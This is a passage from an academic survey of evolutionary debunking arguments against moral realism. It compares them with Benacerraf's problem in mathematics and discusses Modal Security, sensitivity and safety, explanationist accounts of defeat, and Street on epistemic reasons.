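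Another option is to treat the formula as a schema, a pattern with blanks to fill in. Filling the blanks with "lion", "to the left" and "to the right" gives the truth about lions, and every other filling gives another truth of ordinary logic. This avoids making a claim about all properties. Clarke-Doane also mentions principles of mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, but does not develop the idea.

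The schema seems to be enough for an evolutionary explanation. Selection acted through particular encounters, and an animal's overall advantage was the sum of many escapes and meals, each of which falls under the pattern. The pattern is what these cases have in common, so the explanation is not open to the complaint that a list of cases leaves this out. It is hard to see what a further fact about numbers would add.

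It is also not certain that beliefs about numbers evolved. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, points out that evolutionary considerations most clearly give us reason to think we would have beliefs about how many things are around us and how they are arranged. They give much less reason to think that our ancestors were bound to have beliefs about numbers themselves. Those beliefs may have come later, from people who had already learned to count.

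### Why true beliefs about numbers look like a coincidence

If we can explain our arithmetical beliefs without mentioning numbers, it begins to look like luck that those beliefs are true. Paul Benacerraf raised a similar problem in "Mathematical Truth" (1973), long before Joyce and Street wrote. The sentence "there are at least two prime numbers between 10 and 15" has the same form as "there are at least two lions between the river and the hill". If both sentences work in the same way, the first can be true only if there are numbers, just as the second can be true only if there are lions. But numbers have no location and cause nothing, and Benacerraf thought we can know about things only if we stand in some causal relation to them. So the most natural account of what makes mathematics true seems to make mathematical knowledge impossible.

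Hardly anyone now accepts the causal theory of knowledge on which Benacerraf relied. Alvin Goldman, who introduced it, meant it only for empirical knowledge, and even there it has trouble explaining knowledge of general truths. In 1989 Hartry Field restated the problem without that theory. He grants that there are numbers and sets, that mathematicians' beliefs about them are true, and that we start with some reason to hold those beliefs. He then asks how the beliefs come to match the facts about such remote objects so well. He argues that if it seems impossible in principle to explain the match, that undermines the beliefs, whatever reasons we had for them.

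Clarke-Doane stresses that Field asks for little. We don't yet need an explanation of why our beliefs are reliable, as long as finding one doesn't look impossible. The explanation doesn't have to satisfy a sceptic either, so biologists may use their eyes to explain why eyesight is reliable. Perception therefore meets Field's standard, although it fails the strict principle that Vavova discusses.

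If a mathematician may assume that her beliefs are true while she looks for an explanation of why they match the facts, a moral realist may do the same. Skarsaune and Enoch do this when they rely on the badness of pain and the goodness of survival. A debunker who takes her standard from Field therefore has weaker grounds for objecting that they beg the question.

The problem also arises for claims that don't seem to be about objects outside space and time. If "Giving to charity is obligatory" is true independently of us, we can still ask why people came to believe it. Clarke-Doane (2012), in *Morality and Mathematics*, argued that anyone who rejects moral realism because of evolution is under pressure to reject mathematical realism too, though he thought the evolutionary challenge bore no simple relation to Benacerraf's problem. By 2016 he was describing evolutionary debunking arguments as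 restatements of that problem in the respects that matter.

Some realists appeal to intuition. The logician Kurt Gödel thought that we have something like a perception of sets, since the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us" as true. Clarke-Doane argues in *Set-Theoretic Pluralism and the Benacerraf Problem* that this explains at most why it is reasonable to believe the axioms until someone gives us a reason for doubt. It does not explain why an axiom's seeming true should be a sign that it is true. Moral realists who appeal to the obvious wrongness of torture likewise need to explain why an act's seeming wrong should be a sign that it is wrong.

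### Truths that follow from everything

Suppose that Joyce is right after all, and every good explanation of why we believe that 1 + 1 = 2 assumes that it is true. The philosopher Mark Steiner argued for something like this in 1973. He said that whatever theory explains our mathematical beliefs will be a scientific theory, and that scientific theories contain the axioms of arithmetic. It would then be natural to conclude that our arithmetical beliefs are not true by coincidence.

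An example from logic shows why this doesn't follow. In any pub with at least one customer, there is a customer such that, if he is drinking, everyone in the pub is drinking. This is a truth of logic, although it sounds false. If everyone is drinking, the "if" statement is true of any customer. If someone isn't drinking, it is true of him, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false.

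Suppose you can't work this out, so you flip a coin, it lands heads and you believe the claim. The coin and your decision to trust it explain your belief. The claim about the pub follows from that explanation, since a truth of logic follows from anything. But you were right by luck, because if the coin had landed tails, you would have believed the opposite, and the claim would still have followed from the explanation of your mistake. Clarke-Doane says of such a coin flip that the truth need not have had any role in producing the belief.

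Clarke-Doane thinks debunkers overlook this because they confuse the question of whether we have evidence for arithmetic with the question of why the mathematical claims that people find obvious tend to be true. If our best-confirmed theories imply arithmetic, then perhaps the evidence for those theories is also evidence for arithmetic, but it does not explain why the obvious claims tend to be true. Mary Leng contrasts numbers with electrons, which we also believe in because of our theories. We can say how experiments would have gone if there were no electrons. But a realist will find it hard to describe what would be different without numbers in a way that would worry someone who doubts that they exist.

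Joyce could answer that he requires more than logical implication: the truth of a belief has to help explain the belief, as the predator helps explain the alarm. That is a better test, and the coin flip fails it. But the lion example suggests that arithmetic would struggle to pass it too, since logical facts about the lions, rather than arithmetical truths, seem to provide the explanation.

Joyce faces a further difficulty. If a belief's truth can be an accident even when the fact believed helps explain the belief, the fact's absence from the explanation may not be enough to show that the belief is true only by accident. Clarke-Doane suspects that it isn't enough. He proposes a principle called Modal Security, on which information undermines a whole class of beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. Berry (2020), in *Coincidence Avoidance and Formulating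 the Access Problem*, thinks that attempts to state Field's challenge more precisely tend to make it trivial, and that those who find the challenge compelling should stay closer to Field's informal talk of coincidence.

### Making the target bigger

Mathematicians may be able to remove the coincidence without appealing to evolution. In school geometry, according to Euclid's parallel postulate, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. In other geometries there are many such lines, or none. Physicists can ask which geometry describes the space we live in, but pure mathematicians don't ask which is correct, because the postulate is true of some spaces and false of others.

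Pluralists say the same about most of mathematics. Their favourite case is set theory, in which one can construct nearly all other mathematical objects. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that if the usual axioms are consistent, they remain consistent whether we add the hypothesis or its denial. Traditional realists think there is one universe of sets, so for them it is still a deep question whether the hypothesis is true. Pluralists think that it is true of some sets and false of others, that every consistent theory of sets is true of the sets it describes, and that all these sets exist independently of us.

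This would make it easy to have true beliefs about sets, because any consistent beliefs would be true. Clarke-Doane quotes the philosopher JC Beall, who advises, "If you're having trouble hitting the target, then just make your target bigger!" Street's drifting sailor needed luck to reach Bermuda because the island was small, but he would need no luck to reach land if there were an island wherever a boat could drift.

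Clarke-Doane adds that even if many kinds of sets exist, someone who rejects a standard axiom is right only if her word "set" refers to the sets that her theory fits. If it still referred to ours, she would be wrong about them.

Pluralism also helps with only one version of the worry, that we could easily have accepted different axioms. We probably could have. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins imagines that mathematicians had accepted, from the beginning of set theory, the axiom that a smaller set always has fewer subsets than a larger one. He thinks that theories without it might then have seemed to violate something basic about sets. A pluralist can say that those mathematicians would have been right too. But pluralism doesn't help with the worry that sets had no part in producing our beliefs about them, because adding more sets doesn't change that.

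Pluralists can't extend the idea to all of mathematics either. Gödel proved that a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, we can add to them the statement that they are inconsistent, and the enlarged theory will also be consistent. If every consistent theory were true, the enlarged theory would be true, and the usual axioms would be both consistent and inconsistent. A pluralist could say that "inconsistent" means something else in the enlarged theory. But pluralism makes truth depend on consistency, and there would then be no single fact about which theories are consistent. Clarke-Doane therefore holds that arithmetic has only one correct version. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), he adapts a saying of the mathematician Leopold Kronecker to say that God made one set of whole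 numbers "but myriad variations on other structures".

This exception matters because Joyce's example was 1 + 1 = 2. Franklin says that people who compare ethics with mathematics have simple sums in mind, not advanced set theory. He denies that people believe that 2 + 2 = 4 because of axioms about sets. He also denies that geometry supports pluralism. "The plane has a finite number of points" is true of a plane with seven points and false of Euclid's, but only because the sentence doesn't specify which plane it is about. Once we specify the plane, there is a single right answer.

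A mathematical realist could instead defend arithmetic by arguing that our ancestors could hardly have evolved to count in any other way. Researchers have found similar numerical abilities in many animal species, whose social behaviour varies far more. But as Hopster noted, showing that our values were inevitable did not answer Street's argument about them. A debunker who accepts this defence of arithmetic should also allow a moral realist to argue that any social, intelligent species would have come to think that it should look after its young.

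### Can moral realists be pluralists too?

A pluralist about morality would say that our "ought" and the "ought" of Darwin's moralising bees refer to different properties, and that both species generally speak the truth. Street declined to count this kind of proposal as realism. If it is right, selection could have given us almost any coherent values without leading us into error.

Clarke-Doane's 2020 book, *Morality and Mathematics*, argues that this escape doesn't work. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), he agrees that our mathematical beliefs have no better claim than our moral ones to being self-evident, provable or supported by observation. The two subjects differ in what we want from an answer. Two geometers who disagree about the parallel postulate can each accept that the other is right about a different space, which leaves nothing to settle. But a bystander who can divert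 a runaway trolley can't finish deliberating by observing that diverting it would be good in our sense and bad in the bees' sense, because she still has to decide whether to pull the lever.

So practical questions have a kind of objectivity that most mathematical questions lack, since we can't accept every answer at once. Clarke-Doane thinks moral facts don't explain this objectivity, because knowing them all would not settle what to do, as he argued in reply to Williamson. He thinks it comes from the fact that nobody can both pull the lever and not pull it. He concludes that we can account for the objectivity of practical questions only if we are antirealists about them.

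Clarke-Doane argues that even if our "ought" picked out a more fundamental property than the bees' does, it would not follow that our judgments about what to do are better. He borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and the foods one of them calls tasty all contain a certain chemical element. That community's word marks a neater division in nature, but nobody would infer that its members have better taste. Eklund himself sees serious problems in pluralism about what we ought to do, and thinks Clarke-Doane passes over them too easily.

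Sarah McGrath suggests that "ought" may have no rivals at all, just as some philosophers think nothing could be almost like consciousness without being consciousness. Clarke-Doane replies that we could still ask whether to be guided by facts about what we ought to do. To decide whether to rescue a drowning child, you need to know that he is drowning and that you can reach him, but you don't also need to check that rescuing him would be good.

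Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, doubts that having to choose is an obstacle to pluralism. The pluralist wanted to remove a coincidence, and a choice would bring it back only if the person choosing thought that her values fitted the facts better than the bees' did. She can pull the lever without thinking so. Berry also questions whether, weakness of will aside, anyone who understands "ought" could sincerely accept that she ought to do something and still treat it as an open question whether to do it. Learning about the bees might lead her to reconsider what she ought to do, but she would not be choosing between two kinds of "ought".

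Berry's objection seems right about the coincidence, but it is less useful to a moral realist, who usually wants to say that the bees would be wrong to kill their brothers, not just that we won't join them. Franklin's answer suits her better. He thinks ethics is first about what has worth, such as persons, and only then about what to do, so an argument about decisions does not reach the foundations of ethics. But then he needs another explanation of how we came to have true beliefs about worth.

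### What the moral realist gains or loses

If the evolutionary argument counts against arithmetic, Joyce must, by his own standard, reject the argument. The moral realist would then escape it, but she would still need an account of moral knowledge, and mathematicians would need a similar account of mathematical knowledge.

A bolder debunker could give up realism about both subjects. Field rejected numbers, and in 1980 he tried to show that physics could in principle do without them. This position is consistent, but evolutionary biology is full of mathematics, including Hamilton's rule, so a debunker who denies that there are numbers has to restate her own evidence without them. The physicist Sean Carroll prefers a compromise, on which mathematics that describes no part of the physical world establishes only that certain theorems follow from certain axioms. Clarke-Doane objects that whether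 a theory is consistent is itself a question in that kind of mathematics. An inconsistent theory implies every prediction, so if there were no objective fact about whether Carroll's favourite physical theory is consistent, there would be none about whether an experiment had confirmed it.

Paul Horwich thinks mathematics has a defence that moral realists can't use, because scientists need mathematics to explain what they observe and do not need moral claims. Clarke-Doane doubts that a role in science is enough to justify a mathematical belief, and such a justification would still not explain why mathematicians' beliefs match the facts. But a debunker who asks only whether a belief has independent support can accept Horwich's argument and treat mathematics and morality differently. The realist would then have to show, as moral naturalists try to, that moral facts also help to explain what we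 observe.

If pluralism protects mathematics from the debunking argument, the moral realist can adopt a moral version only by accepting that creatures with the values of bees or lions might be right in their own terms. If she rejects moral pluralism, she can still point out that mathematical pluralism does not protect the belief that 1 + 1 = 2.

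## What would make an evolutionary origin a reason for doubt?

A debunker who wants to keep believing in fires, trees and arithmetic needs a principle about when the origin of a belief counts against it. Most debunkers have relied on either the idea that we would have had the same moral beliefs whatever the moral facts were, or the idea that moral facts play no part in explaining why we have those beliefs. Philosophers were already arguing about how the two ideas are related in the 1980s, using an example unrelated to evolution.

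### The burning cat

In an example from Gilbert Harman, you turn a corner, see some children set fire to a cat, and immediately judge that they are doing something wrong. Harman thought ordinary facts could explain your judgement, such as what the children are doing and how such sights affect you. Whether the act really is wrong seems to add nothing to the explanation, so your judgement doesn't seem to be evidence that it is.

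Korman describes a way of checking this that Nicholas Sturgeon suggested. If one thing explains another, the second usually would not have happened without the first. So we ask whether you would still have judged that the children were doing wrong if they had not been. To find out, we imagine a situation as similar as possible to the real one, except that they do nothing wrong. A realist thinks that setting fire to a cat is wrong in any situation remotely like ours, so she has to imagine the children doing something else, "engaged in some robust but innocent fun" such as arm-wrestling or racing their bikes. You would not have condemned that, so she can conclude that the wrongness of the act helps to explain your judgement.

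An error theorist gets the opposite result. She thinks that nothing is wrong, so for her the children actually do no wrong, and you condemn them anyway. The test therefore can't settle whether there are moral facts. Sturgeon thought it could still answer Harman's complaint that moral facts would explain nothing even if they were just as realists take them to be. To assess that complaint, we have to start by supposing that realists are right about moral facts.

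One might object that Sturgeon should leave the burning cat in place and take away only the wrongness, in which case you would surely have made the same judgement. Korman replies that this stricter test would discredit beliefs that nobody doubts. Suppose a reliable thermometer reads 87 degrees and you believe it. If the temperature had been different but the thermometer had still read 87, you would have believed the same thing, but that is no reason to distrust the thermometer.

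But the debunker can point out that the thermometer reads 87 because it is 87 degrees, whereas the wrongness of setting fire to the cat doesn't explain why the children did it. Instead, the act is wrong because of what it does to the cat. Sturgeon's test misses this difference because it concerns only whether two things vary together.

### Sensitivity and safety

Sturgeon was in effect asking whether your judgement about the children is sensitive. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, define this property and a related one, safety:

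- A belief is *sensitive* if you would not have held it had it been false and had you used the same method to form it.
- A belief is *safe* if you could not easily have formed a false belief by the same method, either on the same question or on a sufficiently similar one.

An example from Robert Nozick shows why a belief's sensitivity should be judged by the method that produced it. A grandmother sees her grandson and can tell that he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him at home and told her that he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. Her belief is sensitive because she would have noticed if she had looked at him when he was sick. Safety also depends on how the method does on similar questions, because a bad method sometimes gives a right answer. Someone with a faulty rule for working out tips may correctly calculate that 20% of $9.98 is $2.00, but the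 belief isn't safe if the rule would have failed on the next bill.

Familiar cases of undermining fit these definitions. If you learn that a pill made you believe a claim, and that it could as easily have made you believe the opposite, you have reason to think your belief is unsafe. If you learn that people tend to overrate themselves, you have reason to think your belief that you drive well is insensitive, since you would probably hold it even if you drove badly.

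### Why moral beliefs pass both tests

Clarke-Doane and Baras divide moral truths into two kinds. Some concern particular people or acts, such as that Hitler was wicked. Others are basic principles that connect moral features with ordinary ones, such as that cruelty for fun is wrong. Philosophers widely agree that two acts alike in every ordinary respect could not differ morally. If so, the basic principles are necessary truths, meaning that they are true in every possible situation.

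Beliefs about particular cases are sensitive for Sturgeon's reason. If Hitler had not been wicked, he would have behaved differently, and we would not have called him wicked. Beliefs in basic principles pass the test trivially. On the standard account, if something is impossible, any claim about what would have happened had it been the case is automatically true. So it is true that if cruelty for fun had not been wrong, we would not have believed that it was. But it is also true that we would still have believed it, so passing the test in this way means little.

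Safety is less trivial. A belief can be unsafe because the truth could easily have been different or because we could easily have believed something else. Necessary truths could not have been different. Debunkers often argue that selection was bound to give us the beliefs we have, and if it was, we could not easily have believed anything else. Clarke-Doane points out that an evolutionary argument against a class of beliefs is thus, ironically, a tentative sign that they are safe. If our values could easily have been different, as Ruse's example of the termites was meant to show, they may well be unsafe. But then the reason for doubt is that evolution might have taken another course, not that moral facts are missing from the explanation of our beliefs.

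The same reasoning applies to Street's claim that a match between our values and independent moral truths would be an extraordinary coincidence. Suppose a basic moral principle is true, and there was a 99% chance that evolution would make us believe it. Since the principle could not have been false, there was also a 99% chance that it would be true and we would believe it, so in that sense it was no coincidence that we were right.

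This calculation works only if we assume that the principle is true. Darwin's moralising bees could make the same calculation about their duty to kill their brothers. If their principle conflicts with one of ours, at most one is true, and the calculation doesn't help us find out which, if either. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that this leaves open how confident our evidence entitles us to be that our moral beliefs are true.

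Pellegrino (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism*, goes further, arguing that if moral truths depend on ordinary facts in this way, most of our beliefs about reasons and values are true both in the actual world and in situations close to it. On his view, the debunker can only show that a few of these beliefs are unsafe or repeat the old sceptical point that error is always logically possible.

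### Imagining the impossible

Debunkers usually have a stricter test in mind. Ruse compared two worlds that are alike except that only one contains an objective morality, and said that people in both would think and act in exactly the same ways. Joyce made a similar comparison in 2001. Clarke-Doane and Baras object that removing all the moral facts at once is a stricter test than sensitivity, and that perception would fail it too. If there had been no physical objects but we had somehow had the same experiences, we would still have believed in fires.

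A debunker could instead change just one basic moral principle, even though this means imagining something impossible. If cruelty for fun had somehow been permissible, we would surely still have condemned it. Clarke-Doane agrees that this seems right but thinks it proves too much, because if particles arranged in the shape of a chair had somehow failed to make up a chair, we would still have believed there was a chair. Hartry Field makes the same point about mathematics, where our beliefs would have been the same even if the truths had been different.

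The metaphysician Trenton Merricks accepts this kind of reasoning about ordinary objects. He holds that there are no statues, only atoms arranged like statues. According to Korman, Merricks argues that the atoms would give us the same experiences whether or not they made up a further object, and that once people realise this, seeing a statue no longer justifies them in believing it exists. He compares them to a visitor to the Emerald City who thinks its buildings are green and then learns that his glasses have green lenses.

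Korman gives the same kind of reply that Sturgeon gave Harman. If there are statues, the most similar situation without a statue is one where the plinth is empty and no atoms are arranged like a statue, and nobody would see a statue there. Only someone who already denies that there are statues will think that we would believe in them even if there were none. The visitor's case is different, because he knows from experience what tinted lenses do.

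The table applies the ordinary tests to four beliefs, assuming in each case that the belief is true.

| Belief | Is it sensitive? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fire. | Yes. Without a fire, we would have seen no flames. | Yes, if we could not easily have mistaken something else for a fire. |
| That is a chair. | Yes. Without a chair, we would have seen bare floor. | Yes, if matter arranged like that always makes up a chair. |
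| 1 + 1 = 2. | Yes, trivially. | Yes, if we could hardly have come to count differently. |
| Cruelty for fun is wrong. | Yes, trivially. | Yes, if selection was bound to make us think so. |

All four beliefs pass, so these tests don't support the debunker's argument. If she also asks what we would have believed had the relevant basic principle been false, the beliefs about chairs, sums and cruelty all fail. The belief about the fire may fail too, since a metaphysician could ask whether hot gas ever makes up a single thing.

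### Modal Security

This result matters because of Clarke-Doane's principle of Modal Security. In the version that he and Baras start from, evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. They argue that evidence that undermines a belief without suggesting that it is false must show that the belief lacks something important, and that sensitivity and safety are leading candidates. On this principle, learning that moral facts play no part in explaining our moral beliefs need not give us any reason to give those beliefs up.

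Clarke-Doane is not defending moral realism here. He objects to it on the grounds that knowing all the moral facts would not settle what to do, and this objection does not depend on where our beliefs came from.

Doubts about a belief's safety are not always a reason to give it up. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine a mad scientist who rolled a die and decided to put your brain in a vat unless it landed on six. The die landed on six, so he left your brain alone. You could easily have been wrong about having hands, but learning this gives you no reason to doubt that you have them. They claim only that evidence cannot undermine a belief without raising some doubt of this kind.

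To refute the principle, a critic has to find a case where someone should give up a belief that was bound to be true. In one example, Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime. The last ten numbers he checks all happen to be prime, but he learns that the machine was jammed when it checked them and would have called any number prime. He should stop relying on those answers, even though the numbers could not have failed to be prime and the jammed machine could not easily have given another answer. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that Jan could easily have typed in a number that isn't prime and been misled, so his beliefs were not safe.

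Clarke-Doane and Baras construct a harder case based on one by David Faraci. Aya relies on a computer that gives her the same answers in every possible world, all of them prime numbers. She then learns that it has been picking numbers at random. They doubt that the case makes sense, because a machine that could not have picked any other numbers isn't picking at random. They add that we can describe Aya's method as trusting a random number generator, which in general is very unsafe.

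This reply raises a difficulty, because philosophers don't agree on what counts as the same method. If we may describe Aya's method so broadly, a debunker may describe ours as believing whatever helped one's ancestors to reproduce, and that method could give bees, lions and humans conflicting values. Clarke-Doane and Baras concede that our moral beliefs will be unsafe on some descriptions and safe on others. But they think that on any description, the absence of moral facts from the explanation of those beliefs does not count against their safety. That seems right, since the broad method looks bad because of the variety of values it could produce.

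*Debunking epistemic achievement and undermining defeat* (2022) rejects Modal Security based on a different theory of knowledge, in which knowledge is an achievement that comes from a person's own intellectual abilities, much as an archer's hit can come from skill. If this theory is right, the paper argues, new information can undermine a belief without giving any reason to doubt that it is sensitive or safe.

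### Why should we think our moral beliefs safe?

Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, ask what entitles us to think that our moral beliefs are safe in the first place. Someone who believes that promises create obligations might reason as follows:

1. Promises necessarily create obligations.
2. I could not easily have believed otherwise, because selection favoured this belief.
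3. So I could not easily have been wrong about it.

Line 1 is itself a moral belief, so if learning about evolution undermines moral beliefs, it undermines line 1, and the person then has no reason to accept line 3. A debunker can therefore agree that evidence undermines a belief only if it leaves us unjustified in thinking the belief safe and sensitive, and she will say that the evolutionary evidence does this to our moral beliefs.

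To stop her, her opponents need a stronger principle, which requires the evidence to be a positive reason to think that the belief is unsafe or insensitive. Korman and Locke use a case adapted from Clarke-Doane and Baras to show that this principle is too strong. Wanda wants to know whether worms are insects, and Abe tells her that they are. She trusts Abe only because Ben vouches for him. Then Cas, whom she has excellent reason to trust, tells her that Ben is unreliable. Wanda should now stop believing that worms are insects, even though Cas has only taken away her reason to think that Abe is reliable and has given her no reason to think that he is unreliable.

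Clarke-Doane and Baras allow for such cases by adding that evidence can also undermine a belief by undermining the further belief that it is safe and sensitive. Korman and Locke reply that this again permits the debunker's argument, since she claims that her evidence undermines both. They try several other formulations and find that each one either gives the wrong result in an ordinary case or still permits the argument.

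If Korman and Locke are right, Modal Security doesn't block the debunker's argument, but the debunker still has to explain why her evidence undermines moral beliefs.

### When nothing connects a belief with the facts

Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, begin their explanation with a magic 8-ball, a toy that answers questions by chance. Suppose you have been using one to find out who has a crush on you. When you realise that other people's feelings have no influence on its answers, you should give up the beliefs you formed with it. Clarke-Doane can say that this is because beliefs formed that way could easily be false. Korman and Locke think it is enough to learn that the feelings don't explain your beliefs and your beliefs don't explain the feelings. On their view, this undermines the beliefs directly, not by showing that they are unreliable.

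This reasoning underlies Korman's complaint that third-factor theorists give up their entitlement to moral beliefs by conceding that moral facts don't explain them. The same complaint applies to anyone who accepts Sturgeon's claim that the children would have been racing their bikes if they hadn't been doing something wrong, but concedes that the wrongness of burning the cat had nothing to do with his condemning it. Korman thinks such a person can then no longer rely on his judgement about what is wrong, and so can't use it to work out what the children would have been doing instead.

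Clarke-Doane and Baras think that people care about explanatory connections only because in familiar cases a missing connection is a sign of unreliability. If you learn that you hallucinated a glass of water, you should stop believing the glass is there, because hallucinations are rarely accurate. With truths that cause nothing, such as moral or mathematical ones, a belief may be reliable without any connection, and they think reliability is what matters. Both views can explain ordinary cases, where beliefs that lack the connection are also unreliable. Only strange cases like Aya's could help decide between them, and intuitions about such cases are weak evidence.

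It is also hard to state the explanatory principle correctly. Korman and Locke, in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, accept that crude versions rule out beliefs about the future. Korman develops his own version by correcting simpler ones:

1. You are justified in believing something only if the fact helps to explain your belief. *Problem:* a brain in a vat with ordinary experiences is justified in believing that it has hands.
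2. You only have to believe that the fact helps to explain your belief. *Problem:* you know that tomorrow's sunrise doesn't explain why you expect it.
3. The belief may instead rest on other beliefs that meet the condition, such as beliefs about past sunrises. *Problem:* a young child can justifiably believe that there is an apple in front of her before she has any beliefs about beliefs.
4. You only have to avoid considering whether there is a connection and declining to believe in it. *Problem:* when Korman named his dog Emmylou, the fact that this was her name didn't explain why he believed it. He took it to be her name, and that made it so.
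5. The explanation may run in either direction, from the fact to the belief or from the belief to the fact.

This final version explains why the evolutionary argument threatens realists in particular. A constructivist can meet the condition by holding that our attitudes explain the moral facts. Someone who has never thought about the matter also meets it. A realist fails it if she agrees with Street that selection had nothing to do with moral truth and knows of no other connection between that truth and our moral beliefs.

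Killoren (2021), in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, objects that Korman and Locke's principle is ambiguous. On a narrow reading, anyone who denies the connection must give up her moral beliefs. On a wide reading, she must not combine the denial with the beliefs, but she may drop either. The narrow reading seems too harsh on someone who denied the connection for a silly reason, since she should withdraw the denial instead. Killoren argues that the narrow reading faces serious problems and that the wide one doesn't support the case against non-naturalists. They can defend themselves with a third-factor account that Killoren calls moral occasionalism.

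### Chairs and numbers again

Korman accepts that his principle applies to arithmetic. He says a realist about numbers can't go on believing that 1 + 1 = 2 if she concedes that she believes it for reasons unconnected with what 1 and 1 add up to. He admits it is unclear how mathematical facts could explain anyone's beliefs, but he thinks anyone who rejects both scepticism and antirealism about mathematics has to accept that these facts somehow do.

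On his view, we can keep believing in chairs and trees because we need not make any such concession about them. Moral realists need not make it either, since they can insist, like Sturgeon, that the wrongness of burning the cat helps explain why they condemn it. The principle therefore counts only against realists who concede that there is no such connection or suspend judgement about it. Korman adds that the connection must also be of the right kind, which is difficult to establish even for ordinary objects.

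We therefore have better reasons to believe that facts and beliefs are connected in the case of fires than in the case of duties. We can put out a fire, leave everything else in the room as it was, and watch people stop believing in it. But we can't remove a chair and leave its matter in place, remove the wrongness of an act without changing the act, or remove the number 2 at all. In these cases we can't test whether the fact makes any difference to the belief, so anyone who claims that it does needs another argument.

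Koon's principle that something selected for one job is usually useless for others does not rely on possible worlds or on explanations of particular beliefs. In another of his examples, eight-year-old Jane believes that monsters lurk in her creaking house at night. Her mother explains that timid children were more likely to survive when leopards hunted in the dark, whether or not there was anything to fear on a given night. This gives Jane good reason to distrust her fears, even if nobody tells her how often they are false.

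Koon's principle comes closest to giving the debunker a reason to doubt moral beliefs but not perceptual ones. He thinks selection favoured vision because it gave our ancestors accurate beliefs about the colour, shape and distance of things, and favoured the moral sense because it made them cooperate. But the result depends on how we describe what each faculty evolved to do. Korman's imaginary troglodytes, who see a dog and a tree trunk as one object, get the same benefits from their eyes as we do. If vision evolved to show where matter is and how it moves, our belief that the matter makes up chairs goes beyond that function. Likewise, if our sense of number evolved to keep track of lions, beliefs about numbers themselves go beyond its function.

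## Does the argument undermine our standards of evidence as well?

We can predict little from perception alone. Someone who sees stripes in the grass expects an attack only because she treats what she knows of past tigers as evidence about this one. So if the evolutionary argument undermines our standards of evidence, it hardly matters whether it also undermines our perceptual beliefs.

### The next tiger

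If every tiger anyone has met so far ate meat, we take this as a reason to expect that the next one will eat meat too. Street uses this example in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), where she turns from reasons for action to epistemic reasons, which are reasons for belief. She asks whether the fact about past tigers is a reason because of our attitudes or would be one regardless of them.

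Selection favoured our habit because a creature that always expected the next tiger to be unlike the others would have walked up to it. The philosopher W. V. Quine joked that creatures "inveterately wrong in their inductions", meaning their inferences from past cases to new ones, tend to die before they reproduce. The habit was favoured because it gave our ancestors roughly true beliefs about tigers but, in Street's view as quoted by Vavova, "not because it constituted a perception of an independent fact about reasons". To explain why our ancestors survived, we have to mention that the next tiger did eat meat, but not that the diet of earlier tigers was a reason to expect this.

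The adaptive link account therefore seems to explain our standards of evidence as well as our sense of duty to our children. But the judgement that we ought to feed our children was useful because it got them fed, whereas treating past tigers as evidence about the next one was useful because it led to true beliefs. So even if Street is right, her explanation gives us no reason to doubt that the next tiger will eat meat. At most it gives us a reason to doubt that our standards of evidence have an authority independent of our attitudes.

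A sceptic can still ask how we know that the habit will keep producing true beliefs. Its past success is evidence of this only if past cases are evidence about future ones, so appealing to that success is another case of bootstrapping. David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century, and evolution makes it no worse.

### Why Street accepts the extension

Some critics of Street's 2006 article thought the extension refuted her. They could accept that what we have reason to do depends on our attitudes, but found it absurd to say the same of what we have reason to believe. Street replied that antirealism is the better view of epistemic reasons too. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, reconstructs her argument, which she limits to inductive reasons. She distinguishes two claims that someone might be making about the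 tigers:

- *Likelihood claim.* The diet of past tigers makes it more likely that the next tiger eats meat.
- *Reason claim.* Because it makes this more likely, the diet of past tigers is a reason to believe that the next tiger eats meat.

A realist might hold that the reason claim is true independently of our attitudes. Street replies with a theory of what belief is. On this theory, someone believes something only if she treats whatever she thinks bears on its truth as a reason for or against believing it. Street imagines a man, Ben, who agrees that the moon's lack of water makes intelligent life there unlikely. But Ben thinks that only amusing considerations are reasons for belief, and he announces that there is intelligent life on the moon. Street thinks that Ben doesn't believe this, and that he isn't forming beliefs about the moon at all. If so, nobody can have beliefs while being badly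 wrong about the reason claim, and she infers that its truth depends on our attitudes.

Realists can reject this theory of belief or say that the likelihood claim is already a claim about reasons. In either case, Street repeats her evolutionary dilemma and adds that we don't need independent facts about reasons to explain why our ancestors avoided tigers.

The handout's author finds a gap in the argument about Ben. Ben cannot have beliefs about the moon if he ignores all the evidence about it, but he could still have beliefs about the reason claim itself. He might weigh philosophers' arguments for and against the claim in the ordinary way and conclude that it is false. This conclusion would conflict with the way he reached it, but people often hold views that conflict with how they reason. So even if Street is right about the nature of belief, someone could be mistaken about the reason claim,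 and realists can say that it states an independent truth.

As part of her own positive view, Street also suggests that epistemic reasons might depend on practical ones, so that evidence gives a person reasons only if she has reason to form beliefs on the matter. Rowland (2013), in *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*, discusses a case of Terence Cuneo's that is a problem for views like this. Ella wants only peace of mind, and she is so fragile that she can have it only by ignoring upsetting facts. She has extremely good evidence that her father has cancer. It might be better for her not to think about it, but most of us would say that the evidence is still some reason for her to believe that he is ill. Street could reply that we are only noticing that the evidence makes the illness likely, whatever Ella wants.

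### Can a debunker give us a reason to distrust reasons?

Vavova thinks a debunker cannot target our standards of evidence. The debunker offers facts about our origins as a reason to stop trusting certain beliefs. If those include all our beliefs about what is a reason for what, we cannot recognise that she has given us a reason. Even the principle that we should give up a belief when we get good evidence that it is mistaken is a belief about epistemic reasons.

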